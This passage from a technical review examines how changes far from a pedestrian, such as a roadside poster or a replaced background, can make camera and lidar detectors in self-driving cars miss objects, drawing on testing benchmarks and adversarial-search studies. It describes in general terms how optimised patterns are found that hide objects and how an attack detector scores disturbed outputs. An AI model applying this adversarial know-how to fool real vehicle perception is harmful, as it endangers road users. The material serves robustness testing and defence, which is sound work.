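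*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) introduced MetaOD, a program that applies a similar rule automatically. It cuts an object out of one photograph and inserts it into another without overlapping any object already there. It then checks whether all detections except that of the inserted object have stayed the same. The new detections must reach an mAP of exactly 100% when measured against the original ones. Boxes may shift slightly, but an image fails if even one detection out of twenty is lost.

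MetaOD tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models on 500 COCO backgrounds. It flagged 38,345 of 292,206 images (13.1%), and the rate for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. In one street scene, detections of a cyclist and several cars disappeared after MetaOD inserted another vehicle. Wang inspected about 800 flagged images by hand and found only *recognition failures*, which include both missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there.

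The 13.1% depends heavily on where MetaOD puts the objects. In a pilot with 50 photographs, inserting a bird close to an existing object caused far more failures than inserting it at a random position, so the main test used close positions. When an insertion caused a failure, MetaOD also moved the object towards the centre of the other objects and counted the new image only if it failed too, which added 9,386 images that were all failures.

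| Test | Images | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, random positions | 14,850 | 1,454 | 9.8% |
| Pilot, close to an object | 14,850 | 2,529 | 17.0% |
| Main test, without moved objects | 282,820 | 28,959 | 10.2% |
| Main test, as published | 292,206 | 38,345 | 13.1% |

The share is also a percentage of images, not of objects. The detectors found about seven objects per background on average. If every flagged image had lost one detection, the rate per detection would be below 2%. Some of the changes may be ghost detections that appeared or vanished.

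For all these reasons, the 13% figure cannot be used to estimate how often a car would miss a person. COCO includes images of kitchens and sports fields as well as streets, and losing a single frame is much less serious than the 15 consecutive misses in the requirement above. The pilot provides better evidence about distance. Moving the insertions close to existing objects raised the number of failures by 74%, which is consistent with influence fading with distance. But random positions can also be close to objects, and without results broken down by distance, the pilot cannot show how much influence remains 900 pixels away.

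Wang also used the failures for training, this time with driving images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. A small detector reached an mAP of 9.3 after further training on 900 ordinary images. Adding 900 synthetic images on which it had failed raised this to 10.5, while adding 900 unselected ones lowered it to 8.6. Because the test set had only 100 images and the detector was so weak, these results are only weak evidence that the choice of images matters.

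### Camera and lidar together

When a system uses both a camera and lidar, a test car has to be added to both kinds of data, because the lidar would still show an empty road if the car were pasted only into the image. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, did this with MultiTest, which renders a three-dimensional car model into both. MultiTest places the car on the road with a plausible heading, simulates the laser beams that would hit it, and removes whatever the car would hide.

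MultiTest evaluated five systems on KITTI. Three combined camera and lidar, one used only the camera and one used only lidar. It inserted up to three cars per scene, either at random or with guidance. The guided version kept an inserted car only if it increased a score for missed objects, false detections and misplaced boxes, with more weight on misses and false detections near the vehicle. This is in effect a simple search for scenes that cause detector errors, so results from the random version better indicate performance in ordinary traffic.

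| Average fall in AP, in points | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the image | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Boxes in three dimensions | 8.9 | 22.8 |

A second sensor did not protect every system. For boxes in the image, random insertion lowered the camera-only detector's score by 21 points and the three fusion systems' scores by 2, 6 and 17. The systems differ in much more than their sensors, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to lidar.

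The test does not isolate interference either. The detector must also find the inserted car, so every miss lowers AP. The inserted car may also hide up to 90% of another object before the tool excludes that object from the score. Both effects would lower AP even for a detector that ignored distant content. When Gao and colleagues ran MetaOD on the same systems for comparison, AP fell by less than one point on average.

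Retraining the detector with 20% of the guided test scenes raised average AP on the remaining scenes from 69 to 86. The same program produced both sets, so part of this gain may come from the detector learning what that program's rendered cars look like.

### Replacing the whole background

ContextShift, a benchmark that Zlotnikov and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps an object and replaces its background. It cuts the object out of a COCO photograph along its outline and puts it on a scene photograph from Places365 that contains no detectable objects. The main test uses 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object, and gives each one 30 new backgrounds. The objects come from 30 classes, including people, cars and bicycles. A second test uses 4,952 photographs, most with several objects, and evaluates detection on one object in each.

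All five detectors missed more objects on the new backgrounds. The AP ratio in the table is the average AP across the new backgrounds divided by the AP on the original photographs.

| Detector | False negatives per image, one object | AP ratio, one object | False negatives per image, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | 0.81 | +27% |
| D-FINE | +152% | 0.87 | +57% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | 0.93 | +24% |
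| RF-DETR | +184% | 0.78 | +51% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | 0.89 | +72% |

Misses can rise sharply while AP falls only slightly, because there are few misses to begin with. If a detector finds 95 of 100 objects and then only 87, its misses rise by 160%, from 5 to 13, while its recall falls by about 8%. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the detectors by how many objects they lose, but they do show that neither convolution nor attention protects a detector when the change extends right up to the object.

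False positives fell by 33% to 61% in the main test. Zlotnikov and colleagues treat this as a sign that the detectors suppress detections instead of confusing one object with another. But the original photographs contain clutter that a detector can mistake for an object, and the new backgrounds were chosen to contain no objects, so some of the fall would occur even without suppression.

The researchers also replaced the surroundings with artificial patterns. Across the five detectors, false negatives rose by an average of 13% with a plain colour, 20% with a smooth gradient and 32% with blurred noise. The natural backgrounds in the second test raised them by about 46%, but the comparison is rough because the artificial test counts every object and the natural one counts a single object per image. If the detectors failed only because they lacked their usual context, they should do worst on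 the plain colour, which provides none, but that background caused the smallest rise. The results suggest that unfamiliar content itself also harms detection, and this is the effect relevant to the poster.

### Boxes that never appear

A detector may miss an object because the confidence of its box fell below the threshold or because there was no usable box. To distinguish these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted the objects that had at least one *candidate*, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.01. They also compared the confidence of candidates present both before and after the change.

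They sorted the results by how well the object and the background go together. Their measure, *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), compares how often an object *o* and a type of scene *p* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = log₂[ P(*o*, *p*) / (P(*o*) P(*p*)) ] / −log₂ P(*o*, *p*)

The NPMI of two things is 0 if they occur independently, positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. For example, if 20% of all images show a pedestrian and 1% show a crossing, 0.2% would show both by chance. If 0.8% actually show both, the ratio of the actual to the expected share is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. Dividing by −log₂ 0.008, or about 7, gives an NPMI of 0.29. In the benchmark, a pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

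| Fifth of the backgrounds | NPMI | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in confidence of surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least compatible | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In every group, the loss of candidates is much larger than the change in confidence. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold close to zero. Lowering the threshold is therefore not enough to fix these failures, and a tracker that uses low-scoring boxes would not benefit when the detector produces no box for an object.

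"Fail to form" may be too strong, because a box whose confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.005 also counts as absent and drops out of the confidence comparison. A transformer detector still computes a box for each of its object queries, so the candidate may exist with a negligible score or in the wrong place. In either case, the planner has no usable detection.

In the test with blurred noise, small objects lost the largest share of their candidates, 22% compared with 8.4% for objects of all sizes. An object counts as small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels. The pedestrian's box is larger than that in the full frame, at 40 × 100 pixels, but if the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the box becomes about 13 × 33 pixels and counts as small.

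### Why the most fitting backgrounds also do harm

Detection was best when the background was moderately suitable for the object, and declined towards both ends of the scale. Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute the decline at the lower end to a lack of helpful context. For the upper end, they suggest that detectors learn only a narrow range of features for objects in familiar scenes, such as their usual size, lighting and position, and that a pasted object falls outside this range. They did not test this explanation separately.

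*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern in a seal detector. The detector lost the seal in only 42 of 660 pictures with replaced backgrounds (6.4%), so not every detector depends strongly on the background. Beaches, rocks and winter scenes, where seals might live, accounted for 29 of the 42 losses, while cities and offices caused almost none. Sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animal's features, which would explain part of this difference without any learned expectation about backgrounds.

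The upper end of the scale is the relevant one for driving, because pedestrians are normally found on streets and a street with a new poster is still a street. A test team that places pedestrians only in absurd surroundings could miss failures that occur in ordinary ones.

### How far to trust the figures

Cutting and pasting the object might cause some of the losses. The standard version of ContextShift changes the object's own pixels by trimming and softening its edge, adjusting its brightness by up to 15% and blurring it slightly. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five levels of blending. The lowest level, a plain copy that leaves the object's pixels unchanged, showed the same overall pattern, but the size of the losses varied with the blending.

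The pattern also appeared in 4,952 unmodified COCO photographs. A separate network labelled the type of scene, which gave an NPMI value for each of 36,335 objects. The detectors had 29% to 66% more false negatives in the least compatible fifth of objects than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth. Pasting cannot explain this result, but objects in unusual places may also be smaller, partly hidden or of a class that is harder to recognise, and the comparison does not hold these factors constant. The edited images isolate the effect of the background but may contain traces of editing. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, the pattern is more credible than if only one of them had shown it.

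The size of the effect is much less certain. When the researchers instead sorted the backgrounds by the raw frequency with which object and scene occur together, Faster R-CNN's false negatives rose by 19% rather than 227%, and three of the five detectors missed slightly fewer objects than on the originals. A deliberately meaningless ordering, based on the spelling of the names, increased false negatives by 40% to 126%. The ordering affects which backgrounds the program samples and how much each counts in the average. The 227% figure therefore describes one mixture of backgrounds and is weak evidence about any mixture that a car would meet.

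ContextShift replaces everything up to the object's outline, a margin of zero, so it also does not measure distant changes as defined here. It removes the nearby context that Kayhan and van Gemert found most useful. A variant could keep a band of the original picture around the object and widen it step by step. If the losses disappeared with a 100-pixel band, nearby context would explain them. If they remained with a 300-pixel band, that would be evidence of distant influence.

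### Training with changed backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training images plus about 11,000 edited ones, using a different kind of edit in each run. They tested each version on 990 images kept out of training. The version trained with replaced backgrounds missed 17.7% fewer objects in unmodified photographs, and AP rose from 0.877 to 0.899.

All eight kinds of edit reduced the misses, by 9% to 22%, so the gain is not specific to natural backgrounds. Putting blurred noise around the objects and shrinking the objects reduced them most. The researchers did not do a comparison run with 11,000 unedited copies added, although they cite earlier work in which repeated images made detectors worse.

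The training was meant to address the problem of replaced backgrounds, but the AP ratio on them rose only slightly, from 0.346 to 0.385. Both values are far below the 0.93 for the original YOLO26M in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The paper also reports that this training transferred well to other kinds of edit, with a gain of 11.3 percentage points. That gain is the difference between the retrained detector's average over four tests and the baseline's average over five, including the very hard one with replaced backgrounds. Over the same four tests, the baseline averages 0.872 and the retrained detector 0.879, a gain of less than one percentage point.

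*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for a simpler task, identifying the type of vehicle in a picture. Its synthetic images show sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, with misleading links between vehicle type and setting. Most standard training methods failed almost completely, but swapping backgrounds during training matched the best of them in overall accuracy. The network did not have to find the vehicle among others, so the result may not carry over to a detector in traffic.

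### Tests on driving images

Recent tests for driving use image generators to edit real street scenes, mostly to examine how a driving system responds to changes that should affect its behaviour. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses 400 pairs of original and edited front-camera images for each of four changes: an added pedestrian, a removed lead vehicle, night and rain. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) adds local hazards to scenes from the nuScenes dataset and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. A test for interference instead needs a change that should not affect the system's behaviour.

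Two other works come closer because they run detectors on edited nuScenes scenes. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) removes objects and regenerates them in the same place, and a camera-lidar detector then gives them modestly lower scores. *Controllable 3D Placement of Objects with Scene-Aware Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a camera-only detector's output before and after similar edits. To check the quality of the editing, both papers measure detection of the edited objects but not of the unedited objects around them.

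Image generators also make unrequested changes. In *AutoMT* (2025), which tests driving systems with generated scenes, the generator also removed trees when prompted to add a group of pedestrians. If a generator slightly redraws a pedestrian on the other side of the street, a missed detection no longer shows interference, because the redrawing could have caused the miss.

A tester could avoid this by copying the pedestrian's original protected region back into the edited picture, if the lighting has not changed. Existing pairs of street images could then be used to test detection of untouched pedestrians. If 400 independent pairs produced no failure, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.75%. Supporting the 99.99% requirement above would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and each approach would have to be a sequence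 of frames instead of a single picture.

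## Searches for the most harmful distant change

The tests with ordinary changes choose new surroundings mostly without regard to how the detector responds, so they can easily miss a rare harmful poster. A search uses the detector's responses to choose each new change, and continues until the detection fails or the search reaches its effort limit. A search that finds no harmful change does not show that the detector is safe, because a better search might still find one.

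### Two masks

Nakka and Salzmann describe the search as an optimisation with two masks. A mask is a map of the image with a 1 at every selected pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Mask *M* selects the pixels that may change, and mask *F* selects the places where the output should become wrong. The two masks have no pixel in common, so the search cannot alter the objects to be hidden. In the pedestrian scene, *F* would cover the person and *M* would cover the poster.

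Their networks perform segmentation, which means that they assign a class such as "car" or "road" to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For an image *X* and a network *f*, the search looks for the change δ that minimises

Σ<sub>j in F</sub> *J*(*t*<sub>j</sub>, *f*(*X* + *M*δ)<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>j not in F</sub> *J*(*y*<sub>j</sub>, *f*(*X* + *M*δ)<sub>j</sub>)

while the size of δ stays below a limit. *J* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class. The first sum is small when the network assigns each target pixel *j* a chosen false class *t*<sub>j</sub>. Nakka and Salzmann chose the class of the nearest background, so that a car on the road becomes road. If the network gives "road" a probability of 0.05 at one pixel of the car, that pixel adds 3.0 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.6 reduces this to 0.5.

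The second sum is small when all other pixels keep their original class *y*<sub>j</sub>. This term makes the failure hard to notice because the street in the output still looks plausible, with only the vehicles and people missing. In the experiments, pixels outside *F* kept their class more than 98% of the time in most settings.

The search follows the gradient of this total over up to 100 small steps. It requires the network's parameters, which developers have for their own detector but outsiders usually don't. A developer can use the same method to look for violations of the requirement against interference, with *M* selecting everything outside the protected region. A box detector has no separate output for each pixel, so the detection of the protected object replaces *F*.

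### What happens as the distance grows

To measure the effect of distance, Nakka and Salzmann used 150 images from Cityscapes, a public set of street photographs taken from a car. They used images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture. The search could change only static background, such as road, buildings and sky, at least a given number of pixels from any vehicle or person. The table gives the share of vehicle and person pixels that the model assigned to the false class. Accuracy is the mean IoU on unchanged images, calculated for the regions of each class instead of for boxes.

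| Network | Accuracy | 0 pixels away | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 0.34 | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

The first five rows are the same in the 2019 version of the paper and the 2020 conference version. U-Net appears only in the supplement to the 2019 version. The search stopped once it succeeded on 90% of the target pixels, so 90% is a ceiling.

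FCN, a plain convolutional network, lost nothing at 100 pixels. Araujo and colleagues' figures put the theoretical receptive field of its feature extractor, ResNet-50, at 241 pixels to each side, so pixels 100 or 150 away can in principle affect its output. Their influence was evidently too small for this search to exploit, which fits the bell-shaped influence that Luo and colleagues measured. The search could still have missed a harmful change at that distance.

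The table understates the disturbance to PSANet, which lets every position draw information from all others, because it counts only pixels that took the intended false class. The supplement counts every pixel whose class changed, which gives 97% at 100 pixels and 75% at 150.

These distances apply to images 1,024 pixels wide. They correspond to about 190 and 280 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, so the experiment provides little evidence about a poster 900 pixels away. The distances are also measured from the edge of the nearest vehicle or person, and most pixels of a large vehicle are farther from the change. A small pedestrian's pixels are all close to the edge, so a change at the same distance might affect the whole person more easily.

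Part of the decline in the table may be due to area, because moving the boundary outwards leaves fewer pixels for the search to change. For FCN, the largest change to any pixel was the same with the boundary at 50 and 150 pixels, but the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, fell by half. This suggests that the usable area shrank to about a quarter. PSPNet's fall from 73% to 23% therefore reflects both greater distance and smaller area.

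The largest changes in these distance tests were also strong enough for anyone to notice, at between a quarter and a half of the full brightness range, depending on the network. When the search could change all of the static background, right up to the objects, a limit of 1% of the range was enough for 85% success on PSPNet and PSANet and 29% on FCN. Subtle noise beside an object can therefore be very harmful, but the results at 100 and 150 pixels do not show that subtle noise works from those distances.

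Nakka and Salzmann repeated the distance test with a limit on the total size of the change, but they report two different sets of figures for PSPNet. The main table gives 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, while the supplement gives 56% and 20%. They don't explain the difference. PSANet's results are nearly the same in both places, at 66% to 67% at 100 pixels and 44% to 45% at 150, so the evidence of distant influence doesn't depend on PSPNet.

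### Small areas and reusable patterns

The poster in the running example, at 300 × 200 pixels, covers about 3% of the frame, much less than the whole background. In another experiment, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static background into rectangles, used the search to find the most influential ones, and changed only those. With 95% of the background untouched, the attack still succeeded on 44% of the target pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRN and 1% for FCN. They set no minimum distance here, so some of the rectangles may have been next to the vehicles.

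They also looked for a single pattern that would work in many scenes. They developed it on 100 images, always placing it in the centre, and tested it on 400 others. A pattern covering 2.3% of the image changed the class of 60% of all pixels for PSANet. The shares were 11% for PSPNet, 10% for DANet, 8% for DRN and 4% for FCN, where the damage stayed largely within the pattern itself. This makes PSANet's sensitivity more serious in practice, because an attacker could prepare one pattern in advance instead of designing one for every scene. However, the pattern was not tied to particular objects, and the researchers did not require it to leave the rest of the scene looking normal.

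The small-area results show how far a search can fall short of the worst case. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, PSANet failed on 68% of target pixels when the search could change 25% of the background, and on 80% when it could change only 10%. The smaller area consists of the most influential rectangles from the larger one, so the more harmful change was also available in the larger area, but the search did not find it. Every success rate in this field is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible search would achieve, and only a proof can provide an upper bound.

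### Accuracy or use of context

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because they use more context. Their figures suggest that the cause is this use of context rather than accuracy itself. If accuracy were the cause, developers would have to give up safety in ordinary scenes to gain protection from distant changes.

DANet and FCN have nearly equal scores (0.67 and 0.66), but at 100 pixels the attack succeeded on 43% of DANet's target pixels and none of FCN's. DANet has an attention layer that combines features from all positions, and FCN has nothing comparable. U-Net is by far the least accurate of the six, yet at 150 pixels it did as badly against the attack as PSANet. U-Net first shrinks the feature map, which lets each unit cover a wide area, and then enlarges it again.

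Both comparisons have weaknesses. DANet uses a deeper feature extractor than FCN, with 101 layers instead of 50, so attention is not the only difference. Nakka and Salzmann had to train U-Net themselves, and its low accuracy suggests that any kind of change might disturb it easily. PSPNet allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same 50-layer extractor as FCN and adds pooling at several scales. Its accuracy is 0.07 higher than FCN's, and at 100 pixels the attack succeeded on 60% of the target pixels for PSPNet and none for FCN.

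Designers of segmentation networks have therefore gained accuracy by adding context, but this also let distant disturbances affect the output. However, a network can use a lot of context and still be inaccurate, as U-Net shows, and these experiments do not rule out an accurate network that relies mostly on what is near the object.

### The butterfly effect study

The search by Doan and colleagues needs only the detector's output, not its parameters. It also treats distance as something to maximise instead of fixing it beforehand. Each candidate is a pattern of noise added to the image, and the search scores it on three objectives:

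1. The noise should be weak, as measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. The detections should get worse. For every original box, the program finds the new box of the same class with the highest IoU, counts 0 if there is none, and averages the results. A score of 1 means no change and 0 means that nothing matches.
3. The noise should be far from the original boxes and the buffer around them.

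These objectives conflict, since weak and distant noise usually does less harm. Doan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 101 patterns and repeatedly combines and randomly alters them. It selects first the patterns that no other pattern matches or beats on all three objectives, and among these it prioritises variety. Over 100 rounds, the search tries about 10,000 patterns on one image.

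For the main comparison, the researchers restricted the noise to the right half of KITTI images and looked for effects in the left half. They trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR, each from a different random starting point, and ran the search on 16 images for each copy. Training many copies reduces the risk that one unusual network skews the comparison, but 16 images are a small sample of traffic scenes.

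DETR was more sensitive than YOLOv5, with weaker noise causing larger losses. In one street scene, clearly visible noise on the right had no noticeable effect on YOLOv5's detections on the left, while very weak noise made DETR's box around a car on the left shrink. Doan and colleagues had expected DETR to be more sensitive because attention can connect any two regions of an image. The five kinds of effect described at the start come from both designs together.

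The study does not report how many searches made an object disappear, so it provides no failure rate for either design. The second objective cannot replace a failure rate because its score can be the same whether an object is missing or boxes have only shifted. The researchers describe a score of about 0.6 as a reasonable drop in performance. An image with three objects gets 0.6 if one box is unchanged, another has an IoU of 0.8 and the third is missing. It also gets 0.6 if all three boxes remain but have shifted to an IoU of 0.6. The missing object might lead to a pedestrian's death, while the shifted boxes might make no difference to the planner. As defined, the score also includes boxes in the half of the image that contains the noise.

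YOLOv5's better result could be partly due to the search method. Trying 10,000 patterns covers almost none of the possibilities when each pixel can take several values, and a search that followed the gradient might have found harmful noise for YOLOv5 as well.

Doan and colleagues also say that the attack works equally well on ensembles of up to 16 detectors, whose scores the search averages, but they give no figures. If this holds, running several copies of the same detector and comparing their outputs would give weak protection against distant changes, because one pattern could disturb them all.

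### Separating size from distance

The distance tests on Cityscapes could not fully separate the effect of distance from that of area. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, varied distance and area independently. They attacked five box detectors on COCO photographs by changing a region that did not overlap the target object. The title refers to how an attacker who alters a bench to hide a stop sign can deny intending harm.

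Three of the detectors, YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, are *one-stage* designs, which locate and classify objects in a single pass. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are *two-stage* designs, which first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them. Each search followed the gradient for up to 200 steps and was designed either to make the target vanish, to change its class, or to disturb all detections in the image.

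In the first experiment, a program picked two correctly detected objects at random in each photograph, changed one and checked the other. Li and Shafto used 4,000 photographs for each combination of detector, goal and number of steps. All five detectors failed in some cases. The changes succeeded more often when the two objects were closer together, for every detector and goal, even after a statistical correction for size. They also succeeded more often when the changed object was larger, in every combination except one.

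Targets with lower confidence scores were also easier to disrupt in every combination. This is expected with a confidence threshold, and it means that a distant change can most easily hide the people the detector barely finds in ordinary images.

In the next experiments, the researchers chose the conditions deliberately. In one, they selected targets with a confidence below 0.5 and changed an object that covered more than 25% of the image and was less than 25% of the image away from the target. In the other, they placed a square region beside a random target. Its sides measured 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the image's width or height, and the gap to the target was 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The table gives the results for the most favourable conditions. The goal was to make the target vanish for YOLOv3 and SSD, and to disturb all detections for the other three detectors.

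| Conditions | YOLOv3 | SSD | RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence target, large object nearby | Over 90% | Over 70% | Over 60% |
| Square over 50% of image side, gap under 5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Over 25% |

The different goals make the columns hard to compare directly. But in the random experiment, aiming at the target did not help on the last three detectors, and sometimes did worse than disturbing everything. So these three are probably harder to disrupt than YOLOv3 and SSD under these conditions.

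A square with sides half as long as the image's covers a quarter of the picture. In a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, a gap of 5% of the width is 96 pixels, just inside the 100-pixel margin used earlier for the pedestrian. The near-certain success on YOLOv3 and SSD was therefore with something like the side of a lorry right next to the person, covered in an optimised pattern. The largest gap that Li and Shafto tested in this way would be 384 pixels in this frame, so the small poster 900 pixels away, at 47% of the width, is well outside the tested range.

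In these tests, the search could change pixels by any amount, even from black to white. Li and Shafto repeated the experiments with changes limited to 5% of the brightness range, about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. They report that success fell only slightly, so strong contrast was not essential on COCO.

The effect also depended on what the search altered. For most combinations of size and distance, changing a real object had less effect than changing an arbitrary square. Li and Shafto had no reason to expect this and do not explain it.

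### No settled ranking of architectures

The three studies give a manufacturer only partial guidance on which detector design best resists distant changes, and no network appears in more than one of them.

| Study | More sensitive | Less sensitive | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka and Salzmann | PSPNet, PSANet, DANet, U-Net | FCN, DRN | Gradient |
| Doan and colleagues | DETR | YOLOv5 | Genetic |
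| Li and Shafto | YOLOv3, SSD | RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN | Gradient |

The studies in the second and third rows used different images, searches and measures of success, and YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 are different networks, so the two rows can't be combined into a ranking with DETR at the bottom, the YOLO family in the middle and two-stage detectors at the top. The type of search could even reverse the order of two detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through a transformer's attention weights is often very small, so a gradient search may underestimate how sensitive DETR is, whereas a genetic search does not use gradients.

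Li and Shafto recommend two-stage detectors as a key defence. Their data support this less clearly than they suggest, because RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, held up as well as the two-stage designs. They credit its focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy background examples. However, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN also all use ResNet-50 with the same kind of feature pyramid, which combines feature maps of several sizes, while YOLOv3 and SSD use other feature extractors. The extractor, the pyramid or the training could each explain the robustness, and separating them would require versions of one detector that differ in a single component.

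The results for the five detectors are another reason to doubt that higher accuracy makes a detector more sensitive. YOLOv3 and SSD were the easiest to disrupt and have the lowest mAP, at 33.7% and 29.5%. The other three score between 36.5% and 40.3%.

An architecture label such as "transformer" or "two-stage" is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim. ContextShift supports this conclusion, since both convolutional and transformer detectors missed more objects. A project has to run the search on its own detector, with its own input size and margin.

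### From pixels to a pattern on a wall

All three studies changed stored images. For the pattern to have the same effect on the road, someone would have to print it, and it would have to keep working despite the camera, the weather and the movement of the car. Li and Shafto cite 2019 work by Lee and Kolter on physical attacks that act through an object's surroundings, but did no physical tests themselves.

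*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how a printed pattern's effect changes with the viewpoint, and showed how quickly an optimised pattern can lose its effect once the camera moves. The patterns were attached to the object that the network was meant to get wrong, such as a stop sign, so the results do not show interference.

The researchers photographed seven objects, including three traffic signs and a laptop, with the printed pattern in place, from an average of about 305 positions each. The pattern succeeded if the network, an image classifier, gave the object a false class chosen in advance. This happened in 45% of all photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

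| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | Not given |

For larger tests, Yuan and Zhang built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes, embedded the pattern and rendered it from many viewpoints. The overall success rate in the reconstructions was 46%, almost the same as in the photographs, but this is because larger errors cancelled out. Beyond 3 m and nearly head-on, the success rate was 42% in the reconstructions but 25% in reality. A car has to recognise signs and pedestrians from tens of metres away, and the physical evidence is weakest at long distances.

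They then tested the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on 28 reconstructed driving scenes from the Waymo dataset. They subtracted the misses that occurred without the pattern, because some viewpoints are difficult anyway. A test for distant changes should do the same. The pattern's effect was uneven and often differed between movements in opposite directions, since a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The two detectors also reacted differently to the same movements. The pattern's success from the one viewpoint it was optimised for did not reliably predict its success during the rest of the drive.

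A distant pattern is also harder to keep effective because its effect depends on two places in the image that move relative to each other. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 m during the 15 consecutive missed frames that the requirement allows. If the pedestrian and the poster are both 40 m ahead at the start, the pedestrian's box grows from 100 to 121 pixels in height, and the distance between the two in the image grows from 900 to about 1,090 pixels. A pattern that depends on an exact arrangement would stop working within a few frames, but one like the reusable pattern for PSANet, which worked in hundreds of different scenes, might last longer. Doan and colleagues outline a version of their search that looks for noise that stays effective over a sequence of images, but they give no results for it.

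Physical tests of patterns on objects cannot establish how dangerous a distant pattern would be. Any flat print loses its effect at oblique angles, which should also limit posters along the road, but a poster can be much larger than a patch on a sign.

### Several cameras and a planned path

The searches above all used networks that process one image at a time, but the two masks also extend to driving systems that merge several cameras or earlier frames. *M* could select pixels in the left camera's image while *F* selects a detection in front of the car, or *M* could cover only frames recorded before the pedestrian came into view. In an end-to-end network, *F* could select points on the planned path, and the search would be for a poster that makes the car steer or brake wrongly.

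Results for single images do not transfer to such systems, for the reasons given earlier about several cameras and memory. The damage also needs a different measure, such as how many metres the planned path moves, because a path can shift slightly and still be safe. Results from a search on a merged system would need to use such a measure to be useful in a safety case.

### Recognising a disturbed output

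Nakka and Salzmann also built a detector for their own attacks. It looks for the places where the output has become wrong, which is harder than finding the altered pixels because the image is unchanged where these errors appear. The detector relies on the fact that a car mislabeled as road still produces internal features that differ from those of real road.

For every layer and class, they calculated the average feature vector μ over the training images and the spread Σ of those vectors around it. They then computed the *Mahalanobis distance*, (*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ), from the feature vector *x* at a given position to the nearest class. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9. A small classifier combined the distances from several layers into one score, either for each position or for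 the whole image.

The results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For changes to small parts of the background, the method reached 0.87 to 1.00 for whole images, depending on the network. An earlier method that compares the network's output on overlapping crops reached 0.50 to 0.59, and one that reconstructs the image from the output reached 0.65 to 0.82. Both earlier methods work well when an attack alters the output everywhere, but a local failure leaves most of what they check intact. For individual positions, the new method reached 0.82 to 0.94.

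The whole-image score is less reliable for small failures. In some of the supplement's tests on FCN and DANet, where weak changes altered the class of only 1% to 3% of pixels, the score was between 0.58 and 0.67. The pedestrian in the running example covers even less, 0.2% of the frame. Scores for individual positions suit this case better, since they stayed between 0.83 and 0.88 in the same tests.

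An AUROC of 0.88 would still be far too low for a car. With false alarms in 1% of normal frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would raise one about every three seconds. The experiments also used attacks that were not designed to avoid the alarm, and they did not include ordinary posters, which might affect the features differently from optimised noise.

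## Why high average accuracy does not bound the worst case

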